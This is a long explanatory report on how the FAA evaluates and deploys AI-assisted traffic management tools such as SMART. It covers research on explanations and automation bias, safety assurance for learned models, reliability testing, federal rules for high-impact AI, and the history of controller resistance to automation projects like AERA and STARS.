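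Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, showed a computer's solutions to aircraft conflicts to 21 instructors, former controllers and students in France. One display gave only the solution, and the other added a heat map of the good and bad paths the program had considered. With the heat map, recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload, and participants were more willing to use the system. Both are benefits, but the lower workload could mean either that the map made checking easier or that participants checked less.

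The trainees in Sweden also liked a fuller display and said it helped them understand the reasons for a solution, but they accepted the same share of the advice with or without it. In *ACTER* (2024), an experiment outside aviation, people watched a simulated self-driving car crash and received explanations of how different earlier actions would have avoided it. They rated these explanations as better than the alternative, but the explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failure. The participants were not experts, and controllers might do better with explanations about their own work.

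*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of whether people can check a program's advice. Sixteen people supervised a program that gave advice about simulated traffic, sometimes based on wrong aircraft positions. When they selected an aircraft, their display surrounded it with triangles showing the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict with each neighbor. The triangles used positions broadcast by the aircraft, while the main screen used radar. If a triangle did not line up with the radar position of the neighboring aircraft it represented, one of the sources was wrong.

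In light traffic, people could match triangles to aircraft by eye, but in heavy traffic the triangles overlapped. The researchers then tested a version that explicitly linked each triangle to its aircraft. This version significantly improved people's ability to find and diagnose the faults in complex traffic. It worked by setting two independent sources side by side, so people could check the program's data without following its reasoning.

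However, people who had these links tended to take over from the program whether or not its data were faulty. They avoided some misuse but added some disuse, as the table defines those terms. This may be a good tradeoff for keeping aircraft apart while traffic is light, but a controller who takes over every time gains little from the program and has no time left for other work.

In other experiments, people chose an uninhabited vehicle for a mission with a computer's help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that more information about the basis for a recommendation helped people use it correctly, but telling them how confident the program was did not. *Transparent systems, opaque results* similarly reports that explaining simple features of the program in advance improved performance considerably, while a valid confidence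 rating for each decision was ineffective. These results weaken the case for using confidence displays to reduce over-reliance. They also suggest that some of the explaining should happen in training, where it takes up none of the controller's time on shift.

### Explanations that make bad advice convincing

A good explanation may make people trust a program more even when the program is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can make people more likely to agree with advice, as well as making their decisions more accurate. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that part of the problem may be that designers usually present the extra information with a recommendation. People may then read the information as support for an answer they have already seen, which would encourage automation bias.

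Familiar solutions carry the same risk. Westin warns in his thesis that a program that imitates its user can gain trust regardless of its reliability. In the Swedish follow-up, he and his colleagues nevertheless proposed introducing new tools with advice that closely matches each controller's habits, then gradually moving toward better solutions as trust grows. This addresses a real problem, since controllers can come to trust a tool only by using it, and they may not use one they don't trust. But they would develop that trust while the program mostly repeated what they already thought, so it would be poor evidence about the program's own solutions, which they would later have to judge.

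The experiments on familiarity, the MAHALO trials and the French study were not designed to measure whether people caught dangerous advice, so it is unknown how often explanations mislead controllers. In MAHALO, fuller explanations if anything made people more critical. An explanation's effect may depend on what it contains. A controller can check a planned gap of 6.6 miles or a list of relevant aircraft against what they know about the traffic, but they can't do that with a general statement that the program has found the safest route.

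All the controllers in these studies worked or trained in Europe and handled simulated traffic. US controllers might respond differently, since working practices vary even between centers in the same country. To find out, the FAA could mix a few seriously wrong suggestions into simulator sessions, give explanations to only some of the controllers, and count how often each group accepted wrong suggestions and how often it rejected good ones. The wrong suggestions would have to be rare enough that controllers did not start expecting them.

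The FAA could run the same test more easily with traffic managers who use SMART, because they have more time to read an explanation. The most useful display would probably show the storm's predicted position and the number of aircraft expected in each sector, with and without the reroute. A manager could compare the predicted position with the latest radar picture and ask a sector's supervisor whether the extra flights were manageable. A list of the software's 200 data streams would be more complete but would not help the manager decide about that flight.

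## How the FAA decides that software is safe enough to use

Explanations help people judge one piece of advice at a time. When controllers and traffic managers don't have time to do that, they have to rely on the people who tested the tool, as oceanic controllers do with their conflict probe.

That reliance is only as sound as the approval process. The testers must have examined the tool in the conditions where people now use it and been free to reject it. Users also need to know what the tests found. A traffic manager who knows only that the FAA approved a tool cannot tell whether its forecasts are reliable in a thunderstorm.

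### From hazard analysis to the in-service decision

The Air Traffic Organization, the branch of the FAA that runs air traffic control, follows the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). The FAA defines safety there as a state in which the risk of harm is acceptable, so approval does not mean that nobody expects a failure. Anyone who proposes a change must first work out whether it could affect the safety of air traffic services. If it could, a full analysis has five steps:

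1. Describe the system, including its users and the other systems it interacts with.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Analyze how severe and how likely the effects of each hazard are, given the existing protections.
4. Assess whether each risk is acceptable.
5. Treat the risks by adding protections, and plan how to monitor the results.

Suppose the FAA were analyzing a tool that recommends routes between storms. One hazard is that a gap closes earlier than predicted and too many flights reach the same sector. Staff would estimate how often this might happen and how serious it would be, given that the facility can refuse the route. They might then limit how many flights the tool can send through one gap, and monitor how often sectors receive more traffic than the tool predicted.

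Not every change needs all five steps. If the proposer finds that a change could not introduce a hazard or increase a risk, a short form explaining why may be enough. Otherwise the proposer usually has to convene a panel of experts and people affected by the change. The panel members agree on the risks and produce a longer document. Managers sign this document to approve it and, where necessary, to accept the risk. Higher risks may need signatures from outside the Air Traffic Organization.

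The FAA lists the changes that commonly need a panel, including tests and prototypes in live traffic, new systems used in air traffic control, and new functions for decision support tools. SMART appears to fit this description, so a panel would be the normal route. But the list allows exceptions, and officials might have used the short form if they believed that a planning tool could not create a hazard.

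The manual also ranks ways to reduce risk. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by adding safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The FAA considers training alone normally insufficient. The safeguard officials mention most often for SMART is that people review its recommendations, which is a procedure and so falls in the lowest category. A software limit on how many flights SMART can send to one sector would rank higher.

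For major purchases, the FAA links this work to its spending decisions. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2020) lists the safety documents a program must produce before each decision to continue, beginning while the system is still a concept. Once the system is finished, operational testing shows whether it works with real users and equipment. Officials review the results and any unsolved problems before making the in-service decision, which authorizes operational use.

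Another FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises the Air Traffic Organization and can send observers to panels, but both offices report to the FAA administrator. In October, Rep. Don Beyer asked the FAA to go further by demonstrating SMART's safety through independently verified testing and feedback from controllers, and by publishing the findings, according to FedScoop.

### Why learned models are hard to trace

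Software assurance standards govern how developers write and test code, and they require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes five levels for aircraft software, for failures ranging from catastrophic to harmless. A related standard, DO-278A, applies similar methods to ground systems for air traffic control.

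At the more demanding levels, developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfills it, and all the code back to a requirement. For a conflict alert, one requirement might be to warn the controller when two aircraft will pass within 5 miles. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, such as calculating the distance between two predicted positions, then write and test code for each. If reviewers find code that no requirement calls for, the developers have to justify or remove it.

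This method works badly for a learned model, whose behavior comes from numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples or earn rewards. Mehmeti and colleagues trained a program to steer one aircraft around a no-fly zone. The program is tiny by current standards, but the layout of its neural network implies 17,795 adjustable numbers. Engineers can state what the whole network should do, but they cannot identify which numbers keep the aircraft out of the zone or which, if any, serve no purpose.

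The FAA acknowledges that machine learning breaks the links between software's requirements and its implementation. It adds that engineers may be unable to identify all the ways a learned model could fail, although safety analyses normally list possible failures. They can still trace requirements to the ordinary code that feeds data to the model and displays its results.

The FAA and NASA are exploring an alternative in which developers argue that a system has three properties. "Intent" means the developers have correctly defined what the system should do, and "correctness" means the system does it. "Innocuity" means any part of the system not needed for this causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI.

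For example, a traffic model might be trained on records in which one data feed usually failed at night. It could then treat a missing feed as a sign of light traffic. The model would do well on ordinary tests but forecast empty sectors if the feed failed on a busy afternoon. Reviewers would not find this rule by reading the code, because the model learned it from the records and no programmer wrote it.

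A simpler, conventional program could monitor the model and take over when the model's output looks unsafe. The FAA asks why designers would not use this backup all the time if they can guarantee that it is safe. A likely reason is that it would be inefficient. For instance, it might close all the airspace around a storm, whereas the model searches for usable gaps. For route planning, a conventional program could also reject any plan that put too many aircraft in one sector, but it would miss the overcrowding if it used the same wrong forecast as the model.

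How much these difficulties affect SMART depends on which models it contains. Lawmakers asked the FAA to disclose this, among other things. The older methods would work better for hand-written forecasting rules than for a model that learned from past traffic.

### What a clean record can prove

If engineers cannot establish safety by examining a program, they can run it and count failures. For very rare failures, this takes an impractically long time. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is

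*P(no failures) = e^(−λn)*

A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely. Setting the probability at 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000 hours. This limit is called the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

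Aircraft regulators set a limit of roughly one in ten million flight hours for failures they classify as hazardous, and a much lower one for catastrophic failures. Showing by testing that software fails less than once in ten million hours would take 30 million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years on one computer, or 156 years if all 22 en route centers ran the system around the clock. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 47 million hours.

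The calculation also assumes that testers recognize every failure, that test conditions match those in service, and that the software stays the same, so an update can invalidate much of the record. The FAA wants developers to repeat the safety assurance for each new version of a learned model, which limits how often they can improve it.

The same formula works for recommendations. Even if all 180 reroutes that the FAA reported in November were sound, the upper bound on the share of seriously bad ones would be 3 ÷ 180, or one in 60. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 was seriously bad would require 30,000 sound recommendations in a row. Reaching that number would take about 23 years at the pace of the first 50 days, although nationwide use should shorten that time considerably.

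The FAA can reduce the number of test cases it needs by testing the software and its reviewers separately. If no more than one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously bad and reviewers miss no more than one bad recommendation in ten, at most one in 10,000 will be seriously bad and get through. Testers could support the first figure by checking 3,000 recommendations and finding none seriously bad, and the second by planting 30 bad ones in exercises and finding that reviewers catch them all. But the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the software's real ones.

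### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply the missing hours quickly. A thousand copies of a program, each running at 100 times normal speed, would complete 30 million simulated hours in 12.5 days. Testers can also focus on rare conditions, such as a line of storms combined with a radar failure, instead of waiting for them to occur.

The result applies only to the causes of failure that the simulation includes:

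*real failure rate = rate from causes in the simulation + rate from causes left out*

More simulated hours reduce uncertainty about how the software performs in the simulator, but they do not show how the simulator differs from real operations. If a data feed freezes once in every million hours and the simulator always supplies fresh data, even a billion simulated hours will not reveal the problem. The developers of ACAS X ran into a similar gap with approaches to parallel runways. Simulation therefore works best together with a limited trial in real traffic, where unexpected events can show designers what they left out.

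The FAA could test SMART by replaying the weather and traffic of several past summers and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This would be a fair test as long as the software had not been trained on those days. A replay would give weaker evidence about SMART's reroutes, because nobody knows how pilots, airlines and controllers would have responded to them.

### The FAA's roadmap and the European approach

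The FAA was cautious about AI before SMART. In April 2024 it said it still needed to adapt risk management methods for AI from other institutions, according to FedScoop's *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges*. Tom Reynolds, who leads air traffic control research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, said his group was not working on AI for safety-critical uses. The group favored tools that helped people understand a situation and plan. The FAA presents SMART in the same way.

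In the roadmap, which followed that July, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Testers can examine a fixed version before anyone uses it, but for a changing one they would have to show that the learning process remains safe. The FAA gives lower priority to assuring the safety of learning AI and wants companies to gain experience with low-risk uses first.

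The agency thought internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026 but gave no date for formal guidance. It does not appear to have published a later version of the roadmap.

SMART falls largely outside the roadmap, which covers aircraft and related systems for operations in flight and explicitly excludes AI for using airspace more efficiently. The FAA was preparing a separate strategy for its wider uses of AI. Starting with a planning tool still fits the principle of gaining experience where the risk is lower, though starting around Washington fits it less well. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, lawmakers questioned why the FAA had not begun in less complex airspace.

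The FAA deliberately avoids the word "trust" in its roadmap. It treats AI as a tool and argues that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, takes a similar position. But a traffic manager who uses SMART would still be responsible, because the FAA leaves the decision with people.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap four years before the FAA did, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). EASA's guidance on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that shares their work or acts with little supervision. It also sets objectives for "learning assurance," or evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use and that the model performs well on new data. This evidence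 partly replaces tracing code, since reviewers can examine how developers built a model even if they cannot interpret its numbers.

According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA also distinguishes three kinds of explainability. Developers need explanations that help them find faults in the model, users need explanations while they work, and organizations need them afterwards for oversight and maintenance. The same explanation would rarely suit all three. A developer may want to know which inputs drove a storm forecast, while a traffic manager wants to see where the storm will be. An investigator needs a record of what the manager saw at the time, including any alternatives.

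In October, lawmakers asked whether the FAA logged SMART's recommendations and people's decisions about them. Without those records, an investigator might know which route a flight took but not whether the software had proposed it. The records would also let the FAA check the assumptions it made when approving a tool against what happened later.

### The federal rules for high-impact AI

SMART may also come under government-wide rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, among other things. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it plays this role in safety-critical functions of traffic control systems.

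The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and write an assessment of its effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must also train operators and continue to monitor the AI. They had to document these practices by April 2026, more than five months before SMART entered service. They must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

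The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside OMB's high-impact category because it plans traffic and does not keep aircraft apart. The lawmakers who asked for a pause quoted OMB's reference to traffic control systems, but the category covers only the safety-critical functions of those systems. OMB also accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it.

However, OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. If a facility reroutes 20 flights mainly because SMART predicts congestion, the prediction is arguably a principal basis for the decision, even though a manager approved it. Whether the decision significantly affects safety depends on what happens when the prediction is wrong.

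A pilot program is exempt from the normal practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still follow those practices where feasible and let people who interact with the AI opt out where possible. A 90-day trial around Washington could plausibly have qualified, but use in the airspace of all 22 en route centers is harder to regard as limited in scale.

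The chief AI officer can also waive requirements in writing, but only if following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies generally have to publish summaries of their waivers and of any decision that AI in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. If the FAA concluded that SMART had no safety-critical function, it might not have needed such a decision, so the lack of a public summary would not prove that the agency broke the rules.

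### What is public about SMART's approval

The FAA does not appear to have published a formal safety approval for SMART. It has answered only some of the questions lawmakers asked in October, by describing safeguards and reporting benefits.

| Lawmakers' question | Evidence that would answer it | What the FAA has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FAA make an in-service decision? | A dated decision with the responsible official's name and reasons | The launch date |
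| Did it complete a safety risk assessment? | A signed document listing hazards, protections and a monitoring plan | A safety officer works on the project |
| How accurate is SMART in severe weather or with poor data? | Forecasts compared with outcomes in those conditions | Average time and fuel savings |
| Is it high-impact AI? | A determination and either proof of compliance, a waiver or a pilot certification | No determination |
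| What would make the 90-day trial a success? | Thresholds set before the trial | No specific benchmarks |

The safety assessments may exist even though they are not public, because staff normally upload them to an internal FAA database. Airlines, controllers and passengers therefore have to take the FAA's word for what the assessments contain.

FedScoop reported in September that the FAA would add functions as it tested the platform, trained employees and assessed the results, which suggests that some of this work continued after the launch. Continued testing is normal, but the training should have come first. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that when the FAA extended SMART nationwide in November, it announced results about efficiency, but a reroute that saves ten minutes can still leave a controller with too many aircraft.

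### Whether keeping SMART separate is enough

At the December hearing, Bedford mainly answered questions about safety by saying that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centers, MeriTalk reported. This separation does offer protection, because controllers keep their radar displays, radios and conflict alerts if SMART crashes, and a software fault cannot send an instruction to an aircraft.

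Even with the separation, a mistake can still affect a controller's sector through the traffic it sends there. Suppose planners send 20 flights an hour toward a gap between storms, 90 minutes' flying time from the departure airports. If the gap closes without warning, about 30 of those flights will already be in the air. Planners can hold later departures, but controllers have to find new routes for many of the 30.

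If each new instruction and the pilot's reply take 10 seconds, 30 of them take five minutes of radio time, not counting pilots' questions or requests. Several controllers would share the work, but the flights might converge on the few routes still open, and some could lack the fuel for a long detour. The controllers would have to handle this while keeping the flights apart from other traffic.

The FAA's own safety manual supports this objection. The FAA warns that a risk that is acceptable in one part of the system can create an unintended risk in another, and tells staff to examine how a change interacts with existing procedures. Technical separation is therefore a reason to rate some hazards as less severe, but the others still need to be analyzed.

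People also misjudge storms without AI, as in Bedford's example of the 19 diverted flights. If SMART predicts storms better, controllers should face fewer of these surprises. The FAA also expects more predictable traffic to reduce pressure on controllers, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

It also expects better routing to create more capacity, but filling that capacity with flights would use up part of the benefit. A fault in a shared tool could also affect forecasts for many centers on the same day, whereas traffic managers working separately may each misjudge one storm.

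Such effects depend on local routes and staffing, so a national safety assessment can easily miss them. The FAA therefore expects each facility to consider how a national change will affect its own traffic. NATCA says it had no part in implementing SMART, so controllers' representatives probably had little say in any such local reviews.

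## Jobs, cost and failed projects as other reasons for resistance

US air traffic control still uses little software that chooses actions, and the difficulty of checking the software's advice is only one possible reason. Controllers may also fear for their jobs or object to tools designed without them. Funding for new systems has been uncertain, and some of the software never worked.

If controllers resisted automation mainly because they distrusted its advice, they should have objected most to programs that recommend actions and much less to new screens and keyboards. If they were mainly worried about jobs, they should have objected most to tools that let fewer people handle the same traffic. The FAA's projects since 1981 provide a rough test of these two explanations.

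### The 1981 plan for automatic clearances

In March 1981 the FAA's *The AERA Concept* described a system, originally called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, that would have automated much more than anything the agency uses today. Computers would project flights 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts and resolve them with as little change as possible to the route each crew had asked for. They would then send the clearance to the pilot by data link or artificial voice. The controller would become "the manager of AERA" and deal with emergencies, bad weather and conflicts that the software could not solve.

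The FAA wanted to save fuel and labor. Flights from New York's LaGuardia Airport to Washington had until recently flown at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the 24,000 to 26,000 feet that airlines wanted, which burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel. Controllers had no time to coordinate each flight, so such limits kept streams of traffic apart. But the FAA estimated that flights on one restricted airway in the Northeast would have conflicted with the traffic above them only 1 percent of the time. AERA could have handled those conflicts one by one. It would also have needed fewer sectors and let the FAA manage more traffic without more staff.

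The FAA saw an advantage in controllers no longer having to picture the whole flow of traffic, but later experiments on software failures suggest this would have been a weakness. The planners did prepare for failures. The system would automatically thin out traffic until people could manage it, and neighboring centers would hold backup clearances for aircraft already in the air.

That August, most US controllers went on strike over pay, working hours and retirement, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. IFATCA's *Back To The Future* describes AERA 3, the most automated phase of the project, as launched after the strike. But the FAA had published the concept more than four months before the strike and cited studies of controller productivity from as early as 1971. So the dismissals did not inspire the idea, although they probably made a system that needed fewer controllers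 more attractive.

### Why the Advanced Automation System failed

AERA needed new computers, and the FAA planned to introduce it in the last of five parts of the Advanced Automation System, a program to replace the computers and workstations in towers, approach facilities and en route centers. IBM won the main contract in July 1988. By 1994 the expected cost of the whole program had risen from $4.8 billion to as much as $7 billion, and key parts were up to eight years late. The FAA then canceled some parts and scaled back others. Of the $2.6 billion it had spent, about $1.5 billion was a complete loss, according to *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

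The inspector general blamed overambitious plans, weak FAA oversight of the software work and indecision about what the system should do. In *Advanced Automation System*, Li (1994) gave Congress much the same explanation on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

The FAA wanted key systems to work 99.99999 percent of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM tried to meet this requirement with a very complicated design, and by 1994 its engineers had rewritten each line of the most important software an average of once. For the simpler systems that followed, the FAA accepted up to five minutes of failure a year, or 100 times as much.

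The FAA also kept changing its plans. It took years to settle the format of the electronic strips that would show controllers each flight's details. It had planned to merge more than 230 approach and en route facilities into 23, but dropped most of the mergers in 1993. That change added an estimated $100 million to the cost of redesigning one part of the system.

Lack of money was not the cause. Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested, and withheld some of the rest because the software already had problems. Li also rejected the argument, popular with supporters of a separate air traffic control corporation, that federal purchasing rules were to blame.

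Gary Nelson analyzed the project's costs and benefits at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the FAA. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson (2024) recalls that many colleagues thought the FAA had tried to change too much at once, but he found no clear consensus among those involved about what went wrong. His memoir is useful for understanding the engineers' arguments, but the auditors examined the contract while the records were fresh.

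Neither audit lists opposition from controllers among the main causes. Controllers never received AERA in its planned form, so they had no chance to refuse its advice. The failure did damage trust in the FAA itself. The inspector general found that Congress and the aviation community had lost confidence in its ability to develop new systems. Someone who expects the FAA to deliver faulty software has a reason to resist a new tool even if its advice would be easy to check.

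### Controllers' objections to the STARS displays

After 1994 the FAA ordered the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), a simpler replacement for the equipment in approach facilities. Raytheon won the contract in September 1996 and was to equip 172 facilities by 2005 for about $940 million.

Controllers who assessed the system in 1997 found 98 problems, according to Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors* (2001). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997) describes the main ones. Opaque windows on the screen could cover aircraft. Controllers had to press four keys and use a trackball to change the brightness, which they had previously done by turning a knob. A row of widely spaced dots replaced the solid tail that showed where an aircraft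 had been. The keyboard had an unfamiliar layout, so controllers expected to spend more time looking down at it.

STARS mainly replaced existing equipment, so none of these complaints was about a computer's advice. Tim Helsing, a controller at Baltimore/Washington, said his colleagues supported new technology but wanted to be sure it helped them do their jobs safely (Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997)). The complaints are still relevant to the argument about checking, because a controller would need to see an aircraft to check a computer's advice, and a window can hide it.

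The inspector general traced the problems to haste. The FAA squeezed an estimated 32 months of software development and testing into 25 and chose a commercial product designed for other countries. Controllers had helped write the requirements and choose the contractor, but the FAA waited about a year after signing the contract before asking controllers from a range of facilities to try the system. For its new en route displays, by contrast, the FAA signed agreements with NATCA in 1996 that required a scientific evaluation of how controllers would use the displays and set up a group to settle disagreements.

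In 1997 the only repair to STARS with a price was transparent windows, at $1 million and two months' work. In 2000 the FAA agreed to spend $270 million to address complaints about the system, according to Nextgov's *FAA agrees to $270M fix* (2000). By 2001 the expected cost of STARS had risen to $1.4 billion.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAAs new computer system slow during tests* reports that the changes involved about 800,000 lines of code, and that STARS then took about twice as long as the old equipment to display aircraft positions. A later round of tests produced more than 500 trouble reports, 112 of them serious, according to Route Fifty's *IG* (2001). The FAA had originally compressed the schedule to save seven months, but both the redesign and faulty software delayed STARS. The agency put an early version on hold, began installing a newer one in 2012 and was still finishing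 the work in August 2017 (NATCA's *Connecting the STARS* (2017)).

Asking controllers what they want does not guarantee a good design. *Human Factors Lessons Learned*, an article on several US systems, argues that the developers of the Advanced Automation System heard too many preferences, which changed with each group of controllers, while the developers of STARS heard too few and too late. People do not always perform best with the design they like. Controllers who volunteer also tend to be more skilled than their colleagues, but the article says a system has to suit a below-average controller on a bad day. It therefore recommends giving controllers defined tasks at each stage and measuring their performance.

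### Advisory tools that reached controllers

During the same years, the FAA introduced software that did give advice. NASA's Center TRACON Automation System showed controllers the best runway and landing order for arriving aircraft. Engineers, controllers and specialists in human performance developed it, and trials with working controllers led to many changes. In a controlled test in 1996, the system raised aircraft operations from 102 to 120 an hour, according to *Human Factors Lessons Learned*.

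In an August 1997 magazine article, Dick Swauger, NATCA's technology coordinator, compared this tool to having "a top controller whispering in your ear." A month later, he warned that STARS, which did not give advice, would leave controllers less efficient. One would expect the opposite reactions from someone with a general distrust of software advice.

One official's view does not show what thousands of controllers think, and the reports that users in Denver and Dallas liked the tool are anecdotal. The tool's advice was also fairly easy to check, since a controller can compare a suggested landing order with the aircraft on the screen. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that controllers dislike advice in general, but not against the narrower claim that they resist advice they cannot check.

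The conflict probe is more directly connected to AERA. When the FAA canceled the part of the Advanced Automation System that would have contained AERA, the work continued under other programs, including an early version of the probe. This version kept AERA's conflict prediction but left out its automatic clearances. The probe later became part of ERAM, the system that runs the en route controllers' displays.

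In *U.S. Air Traffic Control Systems, Personnel, and Safety* (Iacopelli, 2024), NATCA's chief of staff named ERAM and DataComm, which sends text messages between controllers and pilots, as joint successes of the union and the FAA. He told senators that leaving the union out of such projects would cause delays and expensive revisions. The history of STARS supports this argument, although the union benefits from making it. That history also makes NATCA's exclusion from the design of SMART look like a repeated mistake.

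### What the research council wanted before going further

The National Research Council panel had advised the FAA to limit automation to suggesting an action when a decision was risky and uncertain. The panel's first report, *Flight to the Future* (1997), gave as one reason that automation was far from able to do the whole job and was especially poor at detecting and handling its own failures. Designers also cannot foresee every situation.

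In 1998 the National Research Council panel left open the possibility of higher automation but set conditions for it. The design would have to keep controllers alert, aware of the traffic, skilled and able to work as a team. It would also have to guard against complacency and provide a way to resolve conflicts if aircraft lost separation. Recovery from a failure should not depend on skills that were likely to fade. The panel also warned that planners who assumed average reaction times could reach very different conclusions from those who assumed the slowest.

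When software suggested a single action, the panel wanted the controller to carry it out by hand or by voice, because this would encourage the controller to review it first. A button that accepted the advice and sent it to the pilot would save time but make it easier to skip that review.

The panel was also cautious about precise reliability estimates, including those used as targets for the Advanced Automation System. It doubted that any analyst would have predicted a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach facility with a backhoe, let alone estimated how likely this was.

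The panel urged the FAA to develop software that would advise controllers on resolving conflicts and keeping aircraft apart. Its doubts were mainly about software that acted without a person's approval. Those doubts would remain even if the software's advice were excellent, because a power cut or a broken data link could still force a controller to take over.

### How much of the resistance is about jobs

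Controllers had good reason to see AERA as a threat to their jobs. The FAA wanted fewer sectors, more traffic for each controller and far fewer facilities. Even people who kept their jobs might have had to move to another city. No US controller ever worked under such a system, so nobody knows how strongly they would have resisted it.

The tools that NATCA praised were not a strong test of job fears either, because none of them removed the person who gives instructions to pilots. The arrival software let an airport handle about 18 percent more traffic in the 1996 test, but more flights can increase the need for controllers as well as the work each one does.

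Layoffs seem unlikely today because the FAA is short of controllers. According to Iacopelli, after a decade of losses, the FAA gained only 15 fully certified controllers and 15 trainees in the 2023 fiscal year, then 140 certified controllers and 189 trainees the following year. The shortage also slows automation, because certified controllers have to help develop and test new tools and train their colleagues to use them, and a facility that cannot fill its shifts has few people to spare for this work.

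The controller shortage does not remove the longer-term concern about jobs. Congress could decide that better software is cheaper than hiring, and NATCA, the controllers' union, has spent years arguing for more hiring. When the union says that technology should complement controllers' judgment and not replace it, it is defending both jobs and safety, and its wording alone does not show which matters more to it.

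Dispatchers are more open about protecting their role. In the summer of 2026, their union launched a lobbying effort called the Operational Control Alliance to teach lawmakers why dispatchers' jobs matter to safety, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Jim Starnes, who leads the effort, said everyone knows who the pilot and flight attendant are but people have no idea dispatchers exist. Dispatchers are also one of the checks on SMART's reroutes, so their interest in keeping their jobs does not make their safety argument wrong.

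Officials have answered the worry about jobs by promising that people will keep making the decisions, but that promise does not cover how many people the FAA will employ. If one controller approved the computer's plans for three sectors, people would still be making the decisions, but the FAA would need fewer controllers.

### The point at which people stop accepting automation

In 2012, Marek Bekier, Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson of the University of New South Wales reported that controllers' acceptance of automation reaches a "tipping point" when decisions pass from the controller to the software. Controllers were willing to accept help in making decisions but much less willing to have the software make them.

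This is consistent with distrust, but also with fear of losing jobs, since software that decides could replace a controller more easily than software that informs one. In a later experiment, described in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier tested people who were not controllers and found the tipping point at the same level. They had no controller's job to lose, so fear of losing one cannot explain their tipping point. The two groups could still have had different reasons for it, and people's answers about an imagined system may not match what they would do with a real one.

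Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) report in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* that controllers valued tools that were easy to use, removed boring and standardized tasks, and kept them mentally challenged. The researchers also note that trust and job satisfaction, the traditional predictors of acceptance, seemed to be losing importance. A controller could therefore believe a program's advice was excellent and still reject the program because approving its decisions all day would be dull, and better evidence of its accuracy would not persuade that controller.

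People can become less willing to accept automation after using it. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017), 40 people learned a computer-based control task and did it once with automation and once without. After using the automation, they were less willing to accept high levels of it. They may have noticed faults or missed doing the task themselves. The FAA therefore cannot assume that using decision-making software will lead controllers to accept it.

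### Unstable funding and the cost of waiting

A lack of money has held back work since the Advanced Automation System, although it did not cause that system to fail. Iacopelli testified that the FAA had asked Congress for only about $3 billion a year for facilities and equipment over 15 years, although it estimated internally that it needed at least $4.5 billion for 2024. Congress generally granted these requests. The FAA spent so much on existing systems that it often replaced equipment only after a failure. It was paying an extra $7 million a month to maintain old copper telephone lines because it lacked the money to replace them quickly.

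The FAA said its budget was also one reason the arrival-spacing software for Reagan National stayed switched off. Flying magazine reported that federal auditors found similar sequencing and spacing tools were still not in operation when the 20-year effort to install STARS at 11 large airports was nearly complete.

Critics of the slow pace argue that caution also does harm. Nelson blamed a "risk-shy strategy" for keeping the oldest radar systems at the largest approach facilities, where the FAA was in effect extending the life of 30-year-old computers. He thought the old systems' limitations, such as their inability to share flight plans well, were a bigger problem than worn-out parts.

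Canceling one segment of the Advanced Automation System left the en route centers with aging mainframes, and the FAA expected to spend about $160 million to replace their hardware, according to GAO (1998). During the dispute over STARS, Nextgov's *FAA delays STARS rollout* (1998) reported a warning that the old radar screens would begin to fail and controllers would have to cover more airspace on each remaining screen.

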